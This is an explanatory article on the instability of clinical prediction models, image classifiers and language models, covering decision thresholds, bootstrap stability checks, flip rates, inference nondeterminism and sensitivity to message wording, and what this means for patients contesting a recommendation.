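# Contesting automated clinical recommendations when the model's output is unstable

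## Automated clinical recommendations and what it means to contest one

An automated clinical recommendation is a diagnosis, treatment, test, referral, length of care or coverage decision that a computer model proposes for one patient. Hospitals, clinics and insurers use such models to estimate the risk of a heart attack, read scans, answer questions about symptoms and decide which services to pay for. Some of these models give the same patient a different answer when a nurse repeats a measurement, when someone runs the program again, or when the developer rebuilds the model on different data. This is usually called instability, meaning that the output changes without a clinically relevant change in the patient. An unstable recommendation might therefore have been different even if nobody had contested it.

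### From patient data to action

A numerical risk score is the simplest case. An equation takes a few facts about the patient, such as age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking, and returns a probability. American cardiologists now use a set of equations called PREVENT-ASCVD to estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, by Khan and Eaton, summarises the 2026 cholesterol guideline's advice for each range of scores. Below 3%, the advice is mostly about lifestyle. From 3% to just under 5%, the clinician considers a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, after talking it over with the patient. From 5% the guideline recommends the drug, and from 10% it recommends a high-intensity dose. Each cut-off is a decision threshold, the score at which the recommendation changes, so two people at 4.9% and 5.1% fall under different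 advice even though their risk is practically the same.

The threshold is chosen separately from the model's equation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that it should depend on the harms of the two possible mistakes. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A threshold of 10% for the more extensive operation means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. A woman with an estimated risk of 20% would therefore get the extensive operation under one reasonable policy and the conservative one under another, and neither result would indicate a fault in the model.

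An image classifier uses a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values that its developers tune on labelled examples. The network turns the pixels of a CT scan or ultrasound image into a score for each possible diagnosis. The software then reports the diagnosis with the highest score, or raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) sketches a possible next step, in which a label of low, medium or high risk leads to monitoring, hospital admission or intensive care, respectively.

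Language models take text, such as a patient's message or a clinician's notes, and write a reply one word fragment at a time, usually choosing each fragment at random from candidates weighted by probability. The reply may contain no number, and often nobody has set a threshold. The change from "stay at home" to "go to the emergency department" occurs in the wording, so anyone who wants to count how often the advice changes must first sort the replies into categories.

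Coverage and allocation algorithms recommend who gets a service and how much of it. An insurer's model might estimate how many days of nursing care a patient needs after a hip fracture, and the insurer might stop paying once those days have passed. The quantity such a model predicts can differ from the one that matters. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) mentions the notorious use of health costs as a measure of health needs. This measure understates the needs of people who don't receive the care they need, because little is spent on them.

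In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe a common structure for automated decisions. A model uses recorded data x̃ to estimate the probability p̂(x̃) that a person has some property, and the decision is positive when p̂(x̃) exceeds a threshold τ. The recorded data may differ from the true data x, and the estimate p̂ may differ from the true probability p. They call a decision epistemically correct if it matches what the true probability given the true data, p(x), would warrant at that threshold, and normatively correct if it matches whether the person actually has the property. If a man whose true ten-year risk is 2%, below the threshold, goes without a statin and has a heart attack, the decision was epistemically correct but normatively wrong. The scheme suits risk scores and classifiers well, but it suits language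 models less well because their written replies seldom include p̂ or τ.

### Advice and outputs that take effect by default

What it takes to contest an automated recommendation depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, an appendix to the American Medical Association's codes for reporting American physicians' services, sorts autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software draws conclusions and offers options, and a physician or other qualified professional must act before any of them takes effect. At Level II, the software initiates the diagnosis or treatment itself, with an alert and an opportunity to override. At Level III, it initiates treatment, and the professional must take the initiative to contest it. The panel in charge of the codes approved revisions to the taxonomy in May 2026. The AMA's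 *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* describes them as sharper definitions within the same core structure, so the wording of the levels may have changed slightly.

American law has made a related distinction since 2016, when a statute excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets that exclusion in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, one condition is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports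 the FDA's position that software for time-critical decisions may fail this condition. The agency did not settle which decisions are time-critical, and its guidance covers only tools for professionals, not those that patients use directly.

The formal freedom to ignore a recommendation means little to a clinician who has no time to examine it. Whether a recommendation works as advice or as a default therefore depends on working conditions as well as design.

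### Contest, override, recourse and audit

To contest a recommendation is to dispute it, or the decision that rests on it, in a way that obliges someone to re-examine it. Published definitions differ in how much more they include. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, define contestability broadly, as a property of a system that lets affected people challenge and influence present outcomes or future decision-making. Huang and Grote limit it to individual decisions. They define it as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision about them be revoked, where "revoked" also covers review, correction and a rerun. For simplicity, they assume that the decision is fully automatic, which is often untrue in medicine because a clinician usually comes between the output and the patient.

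An override is a clinician's decision not to follow a recommendation. It can add care as well as withhold it. In an interview for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), one developer described a clinical system that let staff send a patient to the next stage of review even if the software had not flagged that patient as high risk. An override may protect the current patient without requiring anyone to re-examine the model, which may then produce the same output for the next patient.

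Recourse is anything a patient can do to have an unfavourable decision changed or its harm repaired, including appealing or claiming compensation. Computer scientists use the word more narrowly, for changes people can make to their own circumstances to get a better decision next time. A patient might learn that six months of physiotherapy would qualify her for an operation. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that this kind of recourse assumes the original decision was correct, whereas contesting a decision presumes that it may be wrong.

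An audit examines how a system behaves over many cases. The organisation that runs the system may conduct the audit, or an independent body may do so. Moreira and colleagues give more credit to independent audits in their scoring scheme. An audit can find a pattern that no single patient could see, but it need not decide any one patient's case.

People can contest several aspects of an automated recommendation, and the input data is the easiest. A record may list a man who has never smoked as a smoker, and Freiesleben and colleagues regard such a mistake as a ground for reversal if correcting it would change the decision. Huang and Grote add that the best way to catch these errors is to show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

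A patient may also accept the data but dispute the output. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan to whom a hospital's model assigns a high risk of chronic fatigue. The pattern behind the prediction is sensible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron leads to anaemia and fatigue. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right about 95% of patients, he has a specific reason to think he is in the other 5%. He needs a fair amount of medical knowledge to see this, which is part of why Huang and Grote object to leaving patients to make such arguments unaided.

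A patient might also contest whether a model should be used at all. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, discusses a right to refuse proposed by the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm. In its weak version, patients may refuse diagnosis and treatment planning performed entirely by a model, and in its strong version they may refuse any involvement of a model. Ploug and Holm base the strong version on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the concern that AI systems will come to control important institutions. Hatherley replies that this basis is too broad, because patients have rational concerns about many practices, including managed care, and have no right to refuse them all. His reply does not address a patient who objects that a model is unreliable for people like her.

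Finally, a patient can contest the resulting decision. Huang and Grote observe that a person may use a good prediction badly or make up for a bad one with good judgement, so a fault in the output does not by itself show that the decision was wrong.

### Discrimination and calibration

Developers usually defend a model with accuracy figures, two of which recur throughout the subject. The first is discrimination, the extent to which a model gives higher scores to patients who have the disease or event than to those who do not. The common measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. For example, a model might score two patients with malignant tumours at 40% and 20%, and two with benign tumours at 30% and 10%. The malignant case scores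 higher in three of the four possible malignant-benign pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 means the model cannot tell the groups apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk, about 30 of them will have the event. A model can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order. But even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

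Both figures describe groups. Neither reveals whether a particular patient would get the same answer twice.

### Three kinds of instability

Input instability comes from a small change in the input, such as a repeated measurement or different wording. For example, a second blood-pressure reading, taken a few minutes after the first, might move a patient's estimated risk from 4.9% to 5.1%. The guideline's advice then changes from considering a statin to starting one, even though the patient is no sicker and the equation worked as intended both times.

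Run-to-run variation occurs when a model produces different outputs from the same input. For example, a language model given the same description of chest pain twice might recommend an ambulance the first time and a routine appointment the second. A risk equation doesn't vary in this way, because the same numbers always give the same result. Developers often freeze a language model's parameters before release, but its outputs can still vary if the software draws words at random.

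Retraining instability appears when developers rebuild a model with different data samples or random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start off training. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) built a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack from the records of 500 patients, then rebuilt it repeatedly on resampled versions of those records. For a patient with a 20% risk under the original model, the others estimated anywhere from about 0 to 80%, while the AUC barely changed. A hospital that buys one such model sees only that model's estimate, with no indication of how much the others differ.

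A recommendation can stay the same even when the score behind it is unstable. Riley and colleagues describe a patient whose estimates range from 30% to 100% where the threshold lies between 5% and 10%, so every version of the model would recommend the same thing.

Instability and error are different, though easy to confuse. Lockfisch and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values and found some images that every version got wrong in the same way, so those predictions were stable but incorrect. Conversely, when two equally good models disagree about whether a tumour is malignant, one of them is right, but its answer still depended partly on chance.

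Instability also differs from uncertainty about the outcome. A 30% risk estimate can be stable even though no one knows whether the patient will have the outcome. When Riley and colleagues used all 40,830 patients in their heart-attack data, the predictors explained only about a fifth of the variation in who died, yet the rebuilt models gave each patient much the same risk. Almost all the remaining uncertainty was about which patients would die rather than about the model. More data can reduce uncertainty about the model, but it cannot remove the variation in outcomes that the predictors leave unexplained.

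A third mistake is to confuse instability with a proper response to a real change in the patient. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail overnight, the model should give a different recommendation in the morning. A model that always gave everyone the same score would be stable but useless. In less clear cases, deciding whether a change in the input reflects a change in the patient takes clinical judgement.

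The evidence a challenge needs depends on what it asks for. Huang and Grote distinguish a triggering standard, which requires evidence of a serious possibility of error to start a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that disagreement among equally well-supported models can meet the overturn standard. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models recommend treatment for a patient and 30 do not. If the patient's data are accurate and nobody has good reason to prefer the model in use, their theorem implies that a model from this process has at least a 30% chance of misjudging the patient. That clearly meets the triggering standard. But the theorem does not show which recommendation is wrong, and their examples are loans and accusations of cheating, where the person concerned wants one particular result. In medicine,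 treating and not treating can each do harm, and a reversed recommendation may be as arbitrary as the original. It is therefore unclear what a challenge can establish when a second run might have given the other answer.

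## Why risk scores and image classifiers disagree about the same patient

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a second blood-pressure reading can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a clinic recommends a drug to anyone whose estimated risk is at least 10%. It estimates risk with logistic regression, a standard type of equation for yes-or-no outcomes, which works in log-odds. If p is the risk, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In this clinic's equation, each extra mmHg of systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) adds 0.02 to the log-odds.

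A nurse measures a blood pressure of 138 mmHg, and the equation returns a risk of 9.8%. The odds are 0.098/0.902, or about 0.109, and the log-odds are −2.220. A few minutes later the reading is 140 mmHg. The extra 2 mmHg adds 0.04 to the log-odds, bringing them to −2.180 and the risk to 10.2%, so the clinic now recommends the drug. Two readings on the same arm often differ by 2 mmHg.

The second reading would raise anyone's score a little, but it would change the recommendation only for people close to the threshold. A patient whose risk was 5% at the first reading would need a second reading about 37 mmHg higher to reach 10%.

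A patient can contest this kind of flip fairly easily, by asking for another reading and having someone redo the calculation. The figure of 0.02 is much harder to check. The developer estimated it from one group of patients, and estimating it from another group would have given a somewhat different figure.

### Rebuilding the model on other patients

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, study how much a model's estimates depend on which patients happened to be in the development data. They distinguish four levels of stability, from least to most demanding: the average estimated risk in the whole population, the distribution of estimated risks, the estimates for subgroups and the estimates for individuals. They argue that individual stability will usually matter most because clinicians use these models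 to make decisions about individuals.

A simulation shows that risk models can vary much more in their estimates for one person than in their average estimate for a population. The researchers invented a population in which half the people have the event and a single measurement determines each person's risk. They drew 100 people at random, added ten irrelevant variables and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which shrinks the influence of weak predictors and drops some of them. They repeated this with fresh samples to produce 1,000 models, then applied them all to the same 100,000 people. The average estimated risk was between 42% and 58% in 95% of the models. In a subgroup with low values of the measurement, the average ranged mainly from 10% to 30%. One randomly chosen person with a true risk of about 50% received estimates from 14% to 85%.

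Larger samples improved estimates of average risk more than estimates for individuals. With 5,000 development patients, 95% of the models put the average risk between 49% and 51%, but a person with a true risk of 50% could still get an estimate about 10 points too high or too low. Riley and Collins had earlier recommended a minimum sample size large enough to estimate the average risk to within 5 points. In this population, that is 385 people (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2, rounded up). Individual estimates were still very unstable at that size, because the calculation only covers the precision of the average.

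A real developer has one dataset and doesn't know anybody's true risk. Riley and Collins therefore recommend a bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing new samples by resampling the existing data:

1. Use the finished model to estimate the risk of every patient in the development data.
2. Pick patients at random from those data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear several times and others not at all.
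3. Build a new model from this sample, repeating the original method as exactly as possible, including any selection of predictors and any tuning.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 new models.
6. Store each patient's original estimate alongside all the new ones.
7. Summarise how far the estimates differ.

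One measure of instability is the mean absolute prediction error, the average distance between a patient's original estimate and the new ones. If the original model gives 20% and four new models give 15%, 18%, 25% and 30%, the distances are 5, 2, 5 and 10 points and the mean is 5.5. "Error" is a little misleading here, because the measure compares the new estimates with the original one, not with the truth. For recommendations, Riley and Collins propose a classification instability index, the share of new models that put the patient on the other side of the threshold from the original.

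In a dispute, the developer must in practice run the check, because it requires the development data, which patients and hospitals seldom have. The check also covers only the population that supplied those data. Riley and colleagues warn that resampling a small and unrepresentative dataset may understate the instability.

Riley and Collins ran the check on the heart-attack data that Riley and colleagues used, from the GUSTO-I trial, which included 2,851 deaths. When they built a logistic regression from only 300 of the trial's patients, 21 of whom had died, the new models gave estimates from 10% to 80% for a patient whose original estimate was 50%. Modelling settings also affected the results. Riley and Collins built a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, from 752 patients. With the software's default settings, its average error was 4.7 points, and patients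 with an original estimate of 10% got new estimates from 0 to 50%. Limiting each tree to three levels reduced the average error to 1.9 points. Setting aside 300 of the 752 patients for recalibration raised the error again, to 4.5 points, mainly because fewer patients were left to build the forest.

Such instability isn't inevitable. Riley and colleagues used all 40,830 patients to make 500 bootstrap versions of their lasso regression model, which had eight predictors. The average error was 0.28 percentage points, and the largest for any patient was 2.7 points. If a patient's original estimate was 20%, the bootstrap estimates stayed between about 15% and 25%.

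This model was stable because it estimated few quantities from many deaths. It had about 356 deaths per predictor, and the recommended minimum for this problem is about 7. A version built from 500 patients had only about four deaths per predictor, so adding or removing a few patients could change the whole equation, and the average error was 2.3 points. Sampling error generally shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The full dataset is 82 times as large as the 500-patient sample, which should cut the error about ninefold, and the actual reduction was about eightfold. By the same reasoning, halving the instability requires roughly four times as many patients.

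Some recommendations were unstable even with the large model. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the classification instability index was small except for patients whose original estimate was very close to 10%. In the 500-patient version, instability also affected patients further from the threshold, and some with an original estimate of 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model.

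### Measuring the spread and counting the flips

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, propose two measures that apply to any set of rebuilt models. Suppose a developer has built B models in the same way and each gives the same patient a risk. The empirical prediction interval width is the range that contains the central 95% of those risks:

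width = Q(97.5%) − Q(2.5%)

Q(97.5%) is the value below which 97.5% of the patient's estimates fall, and Q(2.5%) is the value below which 2.5% fall. If Q(2.5%) is 12% and Q(97.5%) is 31%, the width is 19 percentage points.

The empirical decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of models that give the patient opposite recommendations:

flip rate = 2D / [B(B − 1)]

D is the number of pairs that disagree, and B(B − 1)/2 is the total number of pairs. If 30 of 100 models recommend treatment and 70 do not, 30 × 70 = 2,100 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 42%.

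A flip rate of 42% is close to the maximum of 50.5%, which occurs when 100 models split evenly. The rate would also be 42% if 70 models recommended treatment and 30 did not. Riley and Collins's index would be 30% for this patient if the original model sided with the majority and 70% if it sided with the minority. A patient who learns that her recommendation "flips 42% of the time" therefore needs to know whether the rate counts disagreements among all the models or only disagreements with the original one.

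### Random seeds compared with new patients

Models rebuilt using data from the same patients can still differ. Developers usually start training a neural network with random parameter values, then adjust them on small batches of patients in random order. A random seed determines both the starting values and the order. Miller and Blume claim in their abstract that for models with very many parameters, this randomness alone can produce variation "comparable to that produced by resampling the entire training dataset".

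They tested this on simulated patients with five predictors, two of them irrelevant, and a decision threshold of 53%. They built each type of model 100 times on new samples of patients, then 100 times on one fixed sample with different random seeds, and applied every model to the same 10,000 people. The types performed almost equally well by the usual measures. Among models built on new samples of 500 patients, average accuracy ranged from 72.4% to 73.8% across types. The table gives prediction interval widths, in percentage points, for people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

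| Model (number of parameters) | 500 patients: new samples | 500 patients: new seeds | 5,000 patients: new samples | 5,000 patients: new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, fitted without randomness (6) | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, fitted in random batches (6) | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer (281) | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers (33,841) | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

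At 500 patients the claim is too strong. New seeds produced widths of 0.107 and 0.137 in the two networks, about 28% of the widths from new samples (0.389 and 0.491). The choice of patients therefore mattered far more than the seed, although a spread of 11 to 14 points from the seed alone is still large for a patient near the threshold.

The claim is better supported at 5,000 patients, where the seed widths were 54% and 60% of the sampling widths. Using ten times as much data reduced the effect of new samples by about two thirds, but the effect of new seeds by only about one third. As developers add data, the seed may therefore account for a growing share of the remaining instability.

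The figures also suggest that model size alone does not explain the instability. At 5,000 patients, the seed had the largest effect on a logistic regression with six parameters, whose width of 10.5 points exceeded that of a neural network with 33,841 parameters. The same type of equation did not vary with the seed when fitted by a method that involves no randomness. At 500 patients, a logistic regression with extra terms for curves and interactions had a sampling width of 40.7 points, slightly more than that of the smaller neural network.

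Flips were much more concentrated near the threshold than widths were. When two-layer networks were trained on new samples of 500 patients, about 40% of pairs disagreed about people whose true risk was 40–50%, just below the threshold. Only about 2% of pairs disagreed about people whose true risk was 20–30%, although the width for that group was still 41 points. When only the seed changed, about 6% of pairs disagreed about the group near the threshold.

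Miller and Blume then analyzed GUSTO-I, where 7% of patients died, and set the threshold at about 7%. Neural networks again gave more scattered estimates than logistic regression in every condition. But the scatter was greatest among high-risk patients, whose estimates were so far above the threshold that much of the scatter did not change the recommendation. The scatter would still matter if a doctor quoted an estimate to the family, or if the hospital used a higher threshold for another treatment.

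Miller and Blume compared the models' overall performance on two measures, including accuracy. Accuracy is weak evidence of equal quality in these data, because a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 93% of the time. They acknowledge that a single clinical dataset can't show how general the pattern is.

### Choosing another modelling technique

Developers also choose between techniques, and the choice can change a patient's recommendation even when the data and predictors stay the same. The consequence for the patient is similar to that of retraining instability, because a hospital may have no strong reason to prefer one technique to another. Strictly, though, this is a different problem, since the method changes.

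*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) compared five techniques on 6,087 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Ultrasound had confirmed a clot in 1,146 of them. Each model used the same six predictors, including age, cancer and the result of a D-dimer blood test. Ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression (which shrinks the influence of all predictors) and a neural network each had an AUC of 0.84. A random forest reached 0.81, and a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two groups, reached 0.82.

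A missed clot can travel to the lungs and kill, so the researchers set the threshold for suspecting one at only 2%. Patient 195's estimated risk was above the threshold under ridge regression (2.8%) and the support vector machine (10%), but below it under ordinary regression (1.1%), the neural network (1.2%) and the random forest (0%). Patient 1142's estimates ranged more widely, from 3% to 37%, but all were above the threshold.

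The differences across the whole group were large. Ordinary regression flagged 98% of the patients with clots and correctly cleared 31% of those without. The neural network flagged 82% and cleared 75%. Compared with ordinary regression, the network would have missed about 180 more clots and spared about 2,200 more people without a clot from further investigation. Ridge regression had the same AUC as the other two models but put every patient above the threshold.

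Yusufujiang and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to poor calibration in the random forest and the support vector machine, and describe the neural network as well calibrated. Their results cast doubt on the network's calibration near the threshold. About 5% of the patients it cleared had a clot, but the figure should be below 2% for a well-calibrated model. A patient cleared by this network could argue that it understated the risk of the people it cleared, which is a stronger argument than disagreement among models.

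The same difficulty affects a much larger comparison, *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020), which applied 19 prediction techniques to the records of 3.6 million patients in England. One was QRISK3, an established British equation for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The techniques performed similarly across the population, with AUCs of about 0.87. Yet of the 223,815 patients with a QRISK3 risk above 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below 7.5% under another model. For patients with a QRISK3 risk of about 10%, a random forest predicted risks from 2.9% to 9.2%.

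Much of this disagreement was systematic. Many patients leave a practice or die before ten years have passed, and several of the machine learning models treated them as if they had stayed free of heart disease, which made the estimates too low. A neural network's estimates ranged from 23.2 points below QRISK3's to 0.1 points above. Reclassification was also lopsided. Li and colleagues report that only 13.6% of patients with a risk at or below 7.5% moved above it. The 57.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often equally sound models disagree. But bias does not explain all of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues removed the patients with incomplete follow-up, the estimates changed in size but varied as much as before. The same type of algorithm also gave different individual risks when they used a different software package.

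A model may also leave out something that affects the patient's risk, such as where the patient receives care. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* reports the effect of adding a term for each general practice to the QRISK3 predictors. Patients with a 10% risk under QRISK3 then had estimates mostly between 7.2% and 13.7%, but overall discrimination and calibration did not change. Practices differed in how many heart attacks and strokes their patients had, and in record-keeping. Body mass index, for example, was missing for 18.7% of patients in one practice and 60.1% in another. A patient with a score of 10% could reasonably ask whether the difference between practices reflects her health or her practice's record-keeping.

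### Two images of the same patient

An image classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same file. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a systematic review of software that measures bone loss around teeth on X-rays, points out that this repeatability does not extend to a second X-ray. The angle or sensor may differ between exposures. None of the reviewed studies had tested a repeat X-ray.

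An image classifier can give different scores to two images of the same eye. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* compared a classifier's scores on 84 pairs of images, each pair showing the same infant's eye. Plus disease is a widening and twisting of the blood vessels in the retina. Doctors look for it as a sign of severe retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies that can cause blindness. The two scores in a pair differed by an average of 0.142 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 11 pairs (13%), one image scored above the threshold of 0.5 and the other below it.

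Seven of the 11 flips came from one infant, who had plus disease. This infant's 20 images scored from 0.015 to 0.892, and the classifier recognised the disease in only five. Applying Miller and Blume's formula to images instead of models gives a flip rate of 39%, because 75 of the 190 possible pairs disagree. The researchers had paired images with adjacent file names, so some pairs may have differed more in focus or field of view than a photograph and its planned retake would. Thirteen sets of images are also too few to estimate how common such flips are. But a clinic that kept a single photograph of this infant could easily have kept one that the classifier got wrong.

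Computer scientists showed in the 2010s that deliberate changes to an image, too faint for a person to notice, could reverse a classifier's answer. Simply retaking the image can also reverse it.

Risk scores and image classifiers disagree partly because some features of an image repeat better than others. In *Radiomics in Dermatological Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT)*, researchers scanned 40 harmless moles twice, ten minutes apart, and used software to calculate 107 features of each scan. Most shape measurements repeated closely, but texture measurements were more sensitive to how coarsely the software grouped shades of grey. A diagnostic model that relies on texture could therefore give a different answer about a mole that hasn't changed.

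Repeatability also depends on what the model measures. *Deep learning models for deriving optimised measures of fat and muscle mass* compares 19 models on repeat MRI scans. The typical variation within a person was about 2% for one measure of muscle and more than 22% for another, regardless of the model. The researchers say such tests are rare because they require two scans with no treatment in between. *From Infancy to Aging* reports an agreement of 0.994 between repeat scans, where 1 is perfect, for a model that estimates brain age. But this kind of coefficient tends to be high when the people in a sample differ widely, so it doesn't show how often a diagnosis near a threshold would change.

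An image classifier's score, like a risk equation's, can vary without affecting the recommendation. In *Autonomous robotic ultrasound scanning system*, experts, non-experts and a robot repeatedly scanned the same benign lesion, and a model estimated the probability that it was malignant. The robot's images gave the steadiest scores, but even those had a standard deviation equal to 29% of their average. That average was only about 1%, and the model classified the lesion correctly in every set of images from all three groups.

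## How language models change their advice with wording and repetition

Unlike a risk equation, a language model can give a patient different advice when the patient sends exactly the same message twice. Its advice can also change with details that a doctor would probably ignore, such as a typing error or an exclamation mark.

### Why identical text can get different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. The model gives a score to every token that could come next, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

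p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all candidate tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the draw more random as it increases.

Suppose a reply begins "You should", and the only likely continuations are "stay" (at home), with a score of 2.0, and "go" (to hospital), with a score of 1.6. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "stay" is 60%. At 0.7 it is 64%, and at 0.1 it is 98%. Two runs would therefore give opposite advice 46% of the time at 0.7 (2 × 0.64 × 0.36) but less than 4% of the time at 0.1. The model computes each token from the text so far, so the rest of the reply will usually support whichever word was selected. A patient told to stay at home would then read a fluent case for doing so, with no sign that the opposite advice had a 36% chance at a temperature of 0.7.

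At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same message should always get the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still vary at this setting. They vary because computers round after each step of a sum, which means the order of the steps can affect the result. In an extreme example from msuiche's *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

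The order changes because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the software may divide the arithmetic differently when the batch size changes. The same batch would give the same result every time, but a patient has no control over who else is using the service. Willison (2025) quotes the laboratory's conclusion that varying load on the server is the main reason nearly all such services give varying output.

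The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. A long reply is likely to contain such near-ties, and one different token can change everything after it. When the laboratory sent 1,000 identical requests to a large open model at temperature zero, it got 80 different replies, according to msuiche. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. However, replies with different wording can give the same advice, and the experiment did not involve medical questions.

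Operators can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the server. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server had ten requests in progress when an eleventh arrived. The server produced 931 tokens a second when the new request did not need repeatable output, but only about 415 when it did, because the whole batch then had to use slower software. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why operators largely reserve repeatable output for debugging and verification.

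Like batching, reusing stored computation can cause numerical differences. Many servers save the work they did on the opening of one request and reuse it for another that begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this practice by sending each request alone, so that other users' requests can't affect the arithmetic. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved a model's benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A hospital that set the temperature to zero and never changed its model could therefore still get different advice after a software upgrade.

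Finally, a company may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name or telling its users. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, note that closed commercial systems may also include undocumented instructions and safety mechanisms. Replacing a model is more like retraining it than running it again, because a different model produces the new answer. But a patient who gets different answers to the same question in March and April can't tell whether the model was replaced or the same model's output varied.

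### Why wording matters

A risk equation has a fixed list of predictors, so a patient's tone cannot affect the score unless tone is on the list. A language model instead computes its reply from every token in the message, so "really" enters the calculation in the same way as "chest pain". A misspelt word usually breaks into different tokens from the correct one, so even a stray letter changes the model's input. If two pieces of advice have similar probabilities, a small change in the message may reverse which one is more likely.

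The model may also have learned to use writing style as information about the writer. People of different ages, sexes and levels of education tend to write differently, and a model trained on their messages may learn those associations along with medical knowledge.

A patient who rewords a question and gets different advice can't tell whether the wording caused the change, because the model can also answer the same wording differently each time. Separating the two effects requires sending each version many times and comparing how often each piece of advice comes up. Even 20 runs of one version give only a rough estimate. If 14 of them recommend a visit, the 95% margin of error around that 70% is about 20 percentage points either way.

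### Typing errors, tone and gender

In 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, in *The Medium is the Message*, measured the effect of wording after allowing for run-to-run variation. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from the website Reddit. They left out cases in which the patient's sex was medically relevant, then altered each message in nine ways:

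- They swapped the patient's gender or removed all mention of it.
- They made the tone uncertain ("maybe", "I think") or colourful ("wow", "really").
- They put the text entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case.
- They turned full stops into exclamation marks.
- They inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, to imitate typing errors.
- They inserted extra spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions.

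GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med each answered every version three times at a temperature of 0.7. The smaller Llama model then labeled each reply yes or no on whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, whether it told the patient to see a clinician, and whether it recommended a test, referral or other medical resource.

The researchers counted how often the advice changed after each alteration and subtracted how often it changed when they reran the original message. If 17% of misspelt messages and 10% of repeated ones got different advice, the effect of the spelling would be 7 percentage points, but a patient who sent a misspelt message would still have a 17% chance of getting different advice.

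The alterations added about 7 to 9 percentage points on average for advice about managing at home, and about 3 points for each of the other two kinds of advice, so the widely quoted figure of 7 to 9% applies to only one of the three decisions. For advice about managing at home, capital letters had the smallest effect (5.4 points), followed by extra spaces (6.4), typing errors (7.0) and colourful language, which had the largest (12.9).

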